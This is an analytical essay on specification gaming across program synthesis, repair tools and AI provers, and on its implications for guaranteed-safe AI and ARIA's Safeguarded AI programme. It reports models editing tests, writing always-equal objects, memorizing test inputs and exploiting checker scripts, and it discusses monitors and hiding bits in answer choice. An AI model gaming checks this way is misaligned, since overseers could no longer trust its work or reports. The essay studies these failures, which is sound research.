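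A complete synthesis algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists, so extra computing time doesn't uncover new ones. If a robot that blocks the doorway and a robot that delivers parcels both satisfy the specification, the result depends on which one the algorithm returns. In the mazes that Majumdar and colleagues tested, the standard GR(1) algorithm returned strategies that blocked, and their own algorithm did not.

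Many program synthesizers try programs in order of size and return the first that meets the specification. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) extends this method and proves it complete up to any chosen size. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, such a synthesizer will return a program that always outputs the empty list, because that program is much smaller than one that sorts. Raising the size limit does not change the result, because the search has already stopped.

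### Two chances per attempt

AI provers and coding agents usually work by sampling, so the number of attempts matters. Suppose each attempt finds the intended solution with chance p, finds a loophole with chance q, and otherwise fails. After n independent attempts, the share of accepted problems that the tool has solved only through the loophole is

[(1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p − q)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ].

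The numerator is the chance that at least one attempt found the loophole and none found the intended solution. The denominator is the chance that the checker accepted at least one attempt.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of finding the intended solution (p = 0.01) and a 0.1% chance of finding a loophole (q = 0.001), the share of solved problems where the tool has found only loopholes falls from about 8% at 32 attempts to 0.2% at 512. It falls because the tool almost always finds the intended solution eventually. If p = 0, every accepted solution is a loophole, and the tool finds one on 3% of problems at 32 attempts and on 40% at 512.

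A real benchmark contains problems of both kinds. Keeping q = 0.001 throughout, the share depends on how many of the problems the tool can solve properly:

| Problems with p = 0.01 (the rest have p = 0) | Solved only by the loophole, 32 attempts | Solved only by the loophole, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 35% | 62% |

More attempts can therefore raise or lower the share. The number of affected problems can rise while the share falls. In the middle row, that number rises from about 24 to 42 per 1,000 problems.

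These figures assume that someone can pick out the intended solution if both kinds turn up. A tool that stops at the first accepted output can't do this. When p = 0.01, it returns a loophole on q/(p + q), or about 9%, of the problems it solves, however many attempts it is allowed.

The model also assumes that the loophole is available on every problem. This can be roughly true of a fault in a checking script, but a misformalized theorem affects only its own problem, so the number of such errors limits how many solutions can exploit them. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 statements were accidentally easy, and they accounted for two thirds of the successes of a prover that solved 1% of the other problems. They would account for only 17% of the successes of a stronger prover that solved 10% of the others.

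### Resampling until the tests pass

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew 200 programs per task from several language models and accepted the first that passed HumanEval's standard tests. They then judged the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each sample was independent of the ones before. This happened because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later successes came mostly from hard tasks, on which wrong programs were more common. The benchmark results therefore match the bottom row of the table. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

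Assuming the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a correct one, the calculated best limit was at most five attempts for all four models plotted, even with free computing.

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception because an accepted proof is guaranteed to be correct. They list DeepSeek's first prover among the systems that have such a checker. The exception is reasonable for a sound kernel, but not for the script that checked a later DeepSeek prover.

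### An audit of accepted proofs

An audit from August 2026 shows how the number of invalid proofs changes with the amount and type of search. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) compares plain sampling with a tree search that uses the same model and the same number of proof attempts. In the tree search, the model suggests intermediate steps in words, writes complete Lean proofs based on each, and returns more often to steps that scored well. A step's score combines the model's own rating of it with the fraction of its proofs that the checker accepted.

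The checker compiled each proof and looked for `sorry`. The researchers then asked Lean for the axioms behind every accepted proof and rejected those that depended on `sorryAx`. They did this for three provers on four benchmarks. Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model whose training script had missed proofs that were closed by `apply?`, produced invalid proofs that passed the checker, and only on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

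| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

With four times as many attempts, the number of invalid proofs accepted roughly doubled for both methods. For plain sampling, four of the five additional accepted proofs were invalid. The share of accepted proofs that were invalid rose for plain sampling but barely changed for tree search, and at 128 attempts it was nearly the same for both. Tree search produced more invalid proofs that were accepted, but also more valid ones (25 compared with 10).

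With four times as many attempts, plain sampling produced 8 invalid proofs and tree search produced 19. If every problem had offered the same chance of a loophole on each attempt, the numbers would have been about 16 and 43. The loophole was probably much easier to reach on some problems than on others.

This is weak evidence about search in general. Each row comes from a single run, and a few more or fewer proofs would change the shares considerably. The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, had no invalid proofs at any number of attempts. Bodla and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search procedure, though they suggest that tree search could increase the number of invalid proofs from a model that already tends to produce them.

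The other benchmarks show that exploiting a loophole can require skill. DeepSeek's model properly solved at least three quarters of the competition problems in miniF2F, so the two-chance model predicts few invalid proofs there. The two-chance model explains the physics results less well. DeepSeek's model solved about a third of one set of physics problems and even fewer of another, yet none of its accepted physics proofs was invalid. On one of these sets, it wrote the suspicious pattern for only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. The researchers suggest that it lacked the knowledge of formal physics needed to write the Lean code that must surround the exploit.

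It's also unclear whether the audit found DeepSeek's original fault. The researchers used Lean 4.15.0, which is later than any version in which the forum's tests had reproduced that fault. The theorem, which had been missing before, was also present this time, with `sorryAx` among its axioms. The checker may have missed an ordinary hidden `sorry`, which would also make the proofs invalid.

### Larger spaces of candidates

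Adding candidates to a search space never removes a wrong candidate that satisfies the specification, so the set of unintended solutions stays the same or grows. The set of intended solutions can grow too. Whether the tool returns an intended or an unintended solution depends on how common each kind is and on the order in which the tool tries candidates.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, by Fan Long and Martin Rinard, tested whether stronger search finds more unintended solutions, using two program-repair tools, SPR and Prophet. The tools edit a faulty program and stop at the first patch that passes its tests. They search the same space, but SPR orders patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet favours patches that resemble past human repairs. Long and Rinard enlarged the space by letting the tools edit up to 2,000 statements instead of 200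 and by allowing more complicated conditions and replacement values.

For 24 of 69 real defects, at least one version of the space contained a correct patch. Each tool had 12 hours per defect. Prophet's results on these 24 were:

| | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| First passing patch was correct | 15 | 6 |
| First passing patch was wrong | 7 | 11 |
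| No passing patch within 12 hours | 2 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer. Among the defects for which it returned any patch, the share that received a wrong patch rose from 32% to 65%. The time limit explains part of the drop in correct patches, because the largest space had about 12 times as many patch templates to try.

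SPR returned correct patches for 11 defects in the standard space and 7 in the largest. The number of wrong patches hardly changed, from 10 to 9, because SPR ran out of time more often. The larger space raised the share of wrong patches for both SPR and Prophet, but it did not raise their number for every tool. Both tools chose from the same patches in the standard space, so Prophet's better results there show how much the order in which a tool tries patches matters.

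Better tests reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The PHP interpreter came with 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the study. For the other programs, the tools typically found hundreds or even a thousand passing patches per defect, almost all of them wrong. For PHP, they typically found tens, and for three PHP defects the tests rejected everything except correct patches.

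Padhi and colleagues studied a similar effect in synthesis from logical specifications. In the tools they examined, a learner proposes a program that fits a list of examples, and an oracle checks the program against the full specification. If the program fails, the oracle adds a counterexample to the list and the learner tries again. A grammar restricts which programs the learner can propose, and so sets the size of the search space.

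"Overfitting in Synthesis: Theory and Practice" defines the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in a grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. It proves that adding programs to a grammar never lowers this number. It also reports an experiment that ran five tools on 180 problems with six increasingly expressive grammars. Each tool failed on some problems that it had solved with a simpler grammar.

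Researchers recorded one tool's proposals to find out why richer grammars sometimes slowed it down. In 67% of the slowdowns, the tool needed no extra rounds of proposals, which suggests that the larger space took longer to search. In another 27%, it needed more rounds, which suggests overfitting. On one problem, the tool needed 19 rounds with a simple grammar and 88 with the richest. Its intermediate proposals became quite complicated, such as a condition that included x²y > 1, although the final answer didn't need multiplication.

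These wrong programs never reached the user, because the oracle checked every proposal against the full specification and rejected them. The study therefore shows that larger spaces slow a search, but not that they lead it to unwanted programs that satisfy the specification. Program repair has only tests, not an oracle of this kind. As one remedy, the researchers propose running the tool on several grammars in parallel and keeping the first solution, so that a simple grammar can provide the solution when it is sufficient.

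### More capable models

A more capable model usually has a better chance of finding the intended solution, which should lower the share of loopholes. Stroebl and colleagues found that among short programs that passed the standard tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed were faulty.

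*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in much larger projects. Coding agents had to build 30 systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests combined those features, as real use would. For example, a visible test for a database might join two tables, while a hidden test might join, group and filter them in one query.

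Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so their gap between the two scores was smaller, but never zero. The largest gaps grew with project size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution.

More search did not reliably close the gap, which persisted as the agents kept revising their code and widened in several settings. No search method was consistently best. Tree search gave the highest hidden score for OpenAI's Codex agent but the largest gap for another agent, OpenCode.

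Zhao and colleagues call the whole score gap reward hacking, which is too strong because the gap alone doesn't show whether an agent exploited the tests or just wrote bad code. One agent clearly did exploit them, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But many failures came from features that worked separately and didn't share data properly, which could just be bad engineering.

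When the intended solution is impossible, capability can have the opposite effect. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. For example, one task was to count certain integers, and a changed test expected 3 when the correct answer was 2. The instructions told models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a contradiction. Models could therefore pass only by violating these instructions, so p was 0 by design.

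More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected value had been changed, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or code that returned a different answer the second time a test called it.

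The setting also strongly affected how often models cheated. On a set of shorter tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one. When models could stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Allowing repeated submissions had a much smaller effect, raising the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.

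The chance q therefore depends on whether a model can find a loophole and whether it will use one. More capable models are more likely to find loopholes, but training and instructions can make them less likely to use them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found something similar in 21 text games with planted loopholes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won often and rarely exploited the loopholes, and a model's behaviour with one type of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another.

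### Training on the checker's verdict

So far q has been treated as fixed, but it can rise when a model learns by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depend on an automatic check. DeepSeek's prover learned this way.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains why hard problems are especially risky. A model can learn an exploit only if it tries one and the judge accepts it. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards, and on a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

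Suppose a group has eight answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the method scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. A passing answer scores about 0.6 if six of the eight pass, but about 2.6 if it is the only one. A single exploit on a hard problem can therefore have more than four times the influence of a correct answer on an easy one. This fits the suspicion that DeepSeek's 7B prover learned its exploit in training, but doesn't confirm it.

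*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports unintended solutions in tasks where models saw examples and had to state a logical rule that explained them, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right label for each example, so it also accepted answers that listed the labels of individual trains instead of stating a pattern. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, gave such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral did not. GPT-5 is also more capable than GPT-4o, so comparing those two alone can't separate the effect of training from that of capability, but the split followed the type of training across all the models named.

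Other studies suggest that the checker matters more than model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes on medical questions, with another language model as the judge. With a weak judge, about 39% of the newly credited points were undeserved early in training, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. In a run with a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Language-model judges make errors that a formal checker would not, so these percentages don't carry over to Lean or Dafny.

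A more accurate judge can be exploited more often than a less accurate one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared a judge with a more accurate version of it. The trained model exploited the more accurate version in all three runs and the original in only one. The outcome depended on whether the judge accepted the particular exploits the model tended to try, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

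*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a setup in which models could earn reward by making an unsupported claim, for example that a statement was derivable, whether or not it was true. The honest alternative was to produce a certificate that a verifier could check. Models that were better at producing certificates made fewer unsupported claims. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which more capable models exploited a faulty reward more. Both results make sense if greater skill sometimes helps more with the honest route and sometimes more with the exploit.

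Training on formal verification doesn't always lead to blatant tricks. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a small model that had learned to write Dafny by reinforcement learning. The specification was too weak in 60 cases, could not be verified by Dafny in 51, and was trivial in only 4. There is no matching analysis from before training, so these counts can't show whether training made weak specifications more or less common.

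### When the claim holds

Stronger search does not generally produce a larger share of unintended solutions. More attempts can reduce the share when the intended solution is within reach, and more capable models often reduce it. A complete synthesis algorithm can return a better solution simply because it ranks solutions differently.

If the specification and checker stay the same, and a search tool has some chance of finding a loophole but almost none of finding the intended solution, more attempts make the tool more likely to return the loophole. With enough independent attempts, it almost certainly will. A larger search space or a more capable model has the same effect if it makes the loophole easier to find but leaves the intended solution out of reach. Training that rewards the loophole further increases the chance that the tool returns it.

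The condition applies mainly to hard problems, where people are also most likely to use a stronger search. An unexpected success on such a problem therefore needs closer inspection than a success on one the tool usually solves. The condition can stop applying as models improve, because a newer model may find an ordinary solution to a problem that was out of reach last year.

Nobody appears to have tested the claim directly on misformalized theorems, although suitable data exist. Adamczewski found that models resolved roughly ten percentage points more of the 492 OEIS conjectures for each tenfold increase in spending. Mathematicians could review the statements solved at each level of spending to see whether the share of misformalizations falls as the prover solves more of the real problems. They would also have to look for defects that a checker can miss. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus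 4.8's 147 solutions with Comparator, which rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two other proofs that had exhausted the original checker's resources, bringing the total to 144.

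## What the cases predict for guaranteed-safe AI

In guaranteed-safe AI, a verifier checks an AI system's plans or programs against a safety specification before they can affect the world. Synthesis tools, program-repair tools and AI provers work in much the same way, with a search on one side and a fixed specification on the other. Their failures suggest an argument against relying on such a guarantee:

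1. Safety specifications for the open world will be incomplete.
2. AI systems will search hard for outputs that satisfy them.
3. A hard search will find outputs that the verifier accepts but people did not want.
4. Some of these outputs will be harmful, not merely useless.
5. People will not notice the harmful ones in time.

If all five premises hold, a system with a valid safety certificate can still do serious harm. The documented cases support some of the premises much better than others.

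### Specifications for the open world

People make mistakes even in short specifications of simple tasks. CLEVER's annotators spent about 40 minutes on each specification, and auditors still found half of them arguably wrong.

A safety specification may have to define something much vaguer, such as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A designer can substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

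Proponents' own sketches of future applications of guaranteed-safe AI show how easily a specification can omit a requirement. For an AI system that designs climate interventions, the specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. Read literally, it allows a plan that ruins a whole region's harvests. A real team would add to this one-line sketch, but could add only the requirements its members thought of.

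In another sketch, verified software replaces old software. A tool would infer from the old code what it was meant to do, so the specification might repeat the code's mistakes, like the Dafny contract that required n / 3 because the code returned n / 3. The software's stakeholders would also help write the specification, which would give them a chance to object to such mistakes.

As remedies, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using more than one specification, or asking AI systems to criticize a draft specification and find cases where two drafts conflict. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system, since "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to formalize than "the camera software recognizes pedestrians correctly". Learning the specification from human choices is less promising, because even unlimited data usually fit several sets of preferences.

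AI criticism has worked well on theorem statements, as in the *Annals* audit. Its main weakness was that several auditors can miss the same error. This would matter more for a definition of harm, because nobody can test such a definition by trying to prove it.

### Safe without being complete

The best objection to the first premise is that a safety specification only has to exclude what is dangerous, not capture everything people want. If D is the set of dangerous outputs, the specification gap S \ W can be enormous but harmless, as long as S and D don't overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications conservative, meaning that satisfying them is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

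DNA synthesis machines are a standard example. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that predicting whether a sequence could harm someone would require simulating a whole human body for years, which is far beyond current science. Defenders answer that this prediction is unnecessary. A verifier could reject every sequence whose proteins might carry a virus into a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. More simply, a machine could make only the sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved.

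The list is a narrow specification that people can check. The cell-entry test is weaker than it looks, because a virus that attacks crops, or a gene for a toxin, could pass it. Whoever wrote the test would have been very cautious about one danger and overlooked others.

A weak specification can also exclude attacks that its writers never considered. Suppose a network service adds positive numbers, and a proof shows that it meets its only requirement, a positive answer, for every possible input. If some input let an attacker run code of their choice, the attacker could make the service answer 0, which contradicts the proof. So no such input exists, and nobody had to list the ways attackers inject code. The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker could make the system do.

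This argument is valid, but only for the inputs and the parts of the machine that the proof covers. The proofs about lean-zip left out Lean's runtime, where a researcher found a buffer overflow. The argument also rules out only attackers who gain full control. An attacker who can read a password while every answer stays positive has not violated the specification. Finally, the argument is about outsiders who take over a system, while the pessimistic argument is about what the system does when it works exactly as certified. For example, a service that answers 7 to every request meets the specification without any attacker.

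### Errors in the world model

According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof about software depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a correspondence between the formal object and the deployed system. The paper treats these limits on a proof as the conditions that give it meaning. Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a guarantee about an AI system is about a particular machine. It can fail if the formal object doesn't match that machine, even if the specification and the verifier are both perfect.

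Critics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself. Critics also ask how a buyer would know that a proof describes the exact machine in front of them. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include their own uncertainty. A model can do this by assigning probabilities to events or by leaving a question open, for example by listing everything a pedestrian might do and requiring the verifier to check each possibility. If the list includes everything that can really happen, the guarantee holds in reality without anyone predicting what the pedestrian will do.

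This caution has a drawback familiar from reactive synthesis. Each possibility added to the model gives the environment another move, so fewer controllers can guarantee the specification. Eventually the verifier can certify only a controller that stops, or none at all. Critics doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour broad enough to be true but still narrow enough to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show that if a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99% after 100 steps, 90% after 1,000 and 37% after 10,000.

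The bound holds only if ε is right for the policy that the search selected. Engineers who estimate ε from ordinary operation may badly underestimate it, because a search can favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong. The same kind of selection made misformalizations much more common among AI provers' successes than in the collection as a whole. If a model accepts all 500 good plans among 100,000 candidates and wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the 99,500 unsafe ones, about one sixth of the accepted plans are unsafe.

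Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such worries that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. The first reply is right, but the second shows only that some accurate model exists, perhaps inside a neural network that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against understandability.

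### Search against a fixed specification

The second premise is hardly disputed, since the purpose of guaranteed-safe AI is to make use of very capable systems. To limit the pressure, Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. This removes the kind of incentive created when a car scored higher the farther it parked from an obstacle. The requirement does not affect how the system chooses among the many ways to pass, and Lean also only accepts or rejects a proof.

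The third premise is too strong, because more search makes loopholes more likely mainly when the intended solution is out of reach. For a certified AI system, the intended solution is a plan that is useful, safe in reality and provably safe in the model. A cautious world model makes such a plan harder to prove safe, so it can make loopholes more likely. Better provers reduce this risk by making proofs easier to find, and provers have improved quickly.

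Defenders have also proposed requiring the AI system to prove that its answer is the only one that satisfies the specification. The system could then only give that answer or refuse. That choice conveys at most one bit of information, so the system could not hide a message in its choice of answer.

Even when only one answer satisfies a specification, that answer can be wrong. Most practical tasks also have many good answers. If a verifier would accept any of 1,024 delivery schedules, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Defenders would accept this but limit the number of bits.

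### Useless or harmful

Most of the documented outputs were useless and did little damage. Programs returned empty lists, a robot hand kept still, and provers derived theorems from false hypotheses. A user can throw away a useless proof and lose only some computing time.

Exceptions include some GenProg patches that brought back a security hole in libtiff and a SuSLik-generated program that overwrote the list it was supposed to copy.

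Idle solutions are common when satisfying the specification is the whole task, because they are the easiest to find. A certified AI system would often have a separate goal, such as cutting costs, and the specification would limit how it could pursue that goal. Doing nothing would score badly on the goal, so the search would favour active plans that exploit whatever the specification does not restrict. A power grid controller, for example, might have limits on voltage and on the load of each line but no rule about who loses power in a shortage. It could save money by always disconnecting the same district.

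The documented cases therefore probably understate how often an unintended solution would be harmful in such a system, though nobody has measured this. The grid's operators can reconnect a district within the hour, but some of the harm, such as the spread of a pathogen, would be permanent.

### Noticing in time

The flaws took anywhere from days to years to find. Forum members questioned DeepSeek's printed proofs a day after their release, and finding the kernel fault behind the Collatz "disproof" took three days. GenProg's wrong patches went undetected for about three years. People examine sensational claims at once but give little attention to components that seem to work.

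Dalrymple and colleagues propose to monitor the system while it runs and compare what happens with the world model's predictions, rather than rely on chance discovery. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. Switching off the controller without a replacement would be dangerous in a moving car, for example. They would also certify a system for a limited period, after which it must stop or pass verification again.

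Monitoring is needed even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds relative to the world model and monitoring tests that model. One critic finds monitoring sensible but asks why anyone would need it if the guarantee were real. This objection shows that the word "guaranteed" overstates what the method provides.

Monitoring can reveal errors in the world model but generally cannot reveal a gap in the specification. In the grid example, the mistake is in the specification. Everything happens as the world model predicts, including the disconnection of the same district every time, so the monitor has no anomaly to report.

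Defenders describe another design, in which the verifier checks only that a backup controller can still bring the system to safety after the main controller's next few steps. This is easier to prove than safety over a long period. The design still needs a definition of safety, and it cannot help if the harm is done before the backup takes over.

The fifth premise is therefore most convincing for harm that is fast, permanent and outside the specification, and weak for harm that builds up slowly and visibly.

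### Narrow systems

Defenders concede that the method is unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. They recommend it for software and for fields with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples, including AI chips that work only in a certain area or can be switched off remotely.

Much of the pessimistic argument loses its force for limited systems. Their specifications can be short enough to audit repeatedly, and the world model may describe little more than a processor's behaviour. Critics reply that advocates point to closed, well-understood systems when arguing that the method is feasible, but to general AI systems that could outwit people when arguing that it is necessary.

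This criticism is fair, since a proof about a firewall doesn't cover what a general AI system will do with its legitimate permissions. But a verified firewall still limits the damage that an uncontrolled AI system, or a person using one, could cause.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that grew out of these ideas. It began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

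In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities he had planned to develop would soon exist anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models.

ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason. She writes in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

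None of these reasons is a failure of specifications, so the change is not evidence for the pessimistic argument. But it postpones the test that would matter most, a guarantee about a system that interacts with people and machines. The earlier projects on physical systems continue to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

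Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, specifications and assumptions will become the main things people have to trust. The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit both by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also lists as unsolved the problem of how people can know that a proof they did not produce is about the system in question.

Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train models with the programme's tools. He argued in the interview that a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true of the checker gap, but a proof only covers every case of the specification as written. The model that proved the empty list correct for CLEVER's faulty sorting task also satisfied a proof checker. Training on a proof checker's verdicts would reward models for exploiting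 any loophole in the training specifications.

ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes the current stage. ARIA plans to spend £20 million on three to six "blue teams", which build and verify security software, and one independent "red team", which attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams work for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the last week is for review. ARIA argues that if a program provably stays within its specified behaviour, an attacker has nothing left to find. It wants a red team because, as it acknowledges, the specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may omit real ones, and the trusted parts of the system may rest on false assumptions.

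According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA was still accepting proposals from blue teams in early December 2026 and had not yet announced the teams chosen from the first round.

### Five predictions

The documented cases suggest what will probably go wrong first if people build certified AI systems. The numbers in these predictions are rough judgments, but they are specific enough to be proved wrong.

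| Kind of case | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Certified controllers will switch to their backups much more often than real danger requires. | Most switches turn out to have been necessary. |
| Falsified assumptions | If a controller can influence a condition that its guarantee assumes, the condition will fail more often than under the controller it replaced. | The failure rates are about the same across many such controllers. |
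| Omitted requirements | Most successful attacks on verified software will use something that the specification or the description of possible attacks left out. | Most attacks violate a requirement that the builders had stated and supposedly proved. |
| Misstatement | In the first large safety specifications, at least one requirement in ten will not mean what its authors intended, even after human review. | A careful audit finds fewer than one in fifty. |
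| Checker faults | In ordinary use, the scripts around the kernel will fail before the kernel does. | An AI system exploits a kernel fault while working on an ordinary task. |

The system should rarely do nothing at all, because defenders of guaranteed-safe AI want the certificate to cover the task as well as the hazards. It would instead be passive by switching to the backup controller, which it must do whenever it can't certify the next step. A cautious world model makes that certification harder. Engineers can record each switch and later check whether the main controller's plan would have been dangerous.

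A hypothetical chemical plant illustrates the second prediction. Its guarantee assumes that operators answer every alarm within five minutes. If the controller raises hundreds of alarms an hour, operators can't keep up, and the guarantee no longer applies. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues mention a remedy of requiring the system to stay within the range where the theory is accurate. In the plant, this would mean requiring the controller to keep the assumption about operators true. That works only if the designers know where the range ends, and few people could say how many alarms an operator can handle.

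ARIA's red team could test the third prediction soon. If three to six blue teams each complete five to eight cycles, there will be 15 to 48 rounds of attacks. The red team reports to the builders and to ARIA, so outsiders could check the prediction only if ARIA published the cause of each successful attack. A lack of successful attacks would count against the first premise of the pessimistic argument, but only if the software became more complex with each cycle and the red team was demonstrably good.

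The one-in-ten figure for misstatements is lower than the error rates audits found in the *Annals* formalizations (22%) and in *Formal Conjectures* (at least 14%). Safety specifications may get more careful review, but they will also depend on longer and less familiar definitions. An audit that finds few errors would be convincing only if the auditors also found most of the errors planted to test them.

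The last prediction follows from how the known checker faults were found. DeepSeek's prover got past a script during training, whereas people or AI systems found the faults in Lean's kernel by searching for them. The prediction assumes that the AI system can submit only text to the verifier and, unlike Hanson, cannot run custom code beside the kernel.
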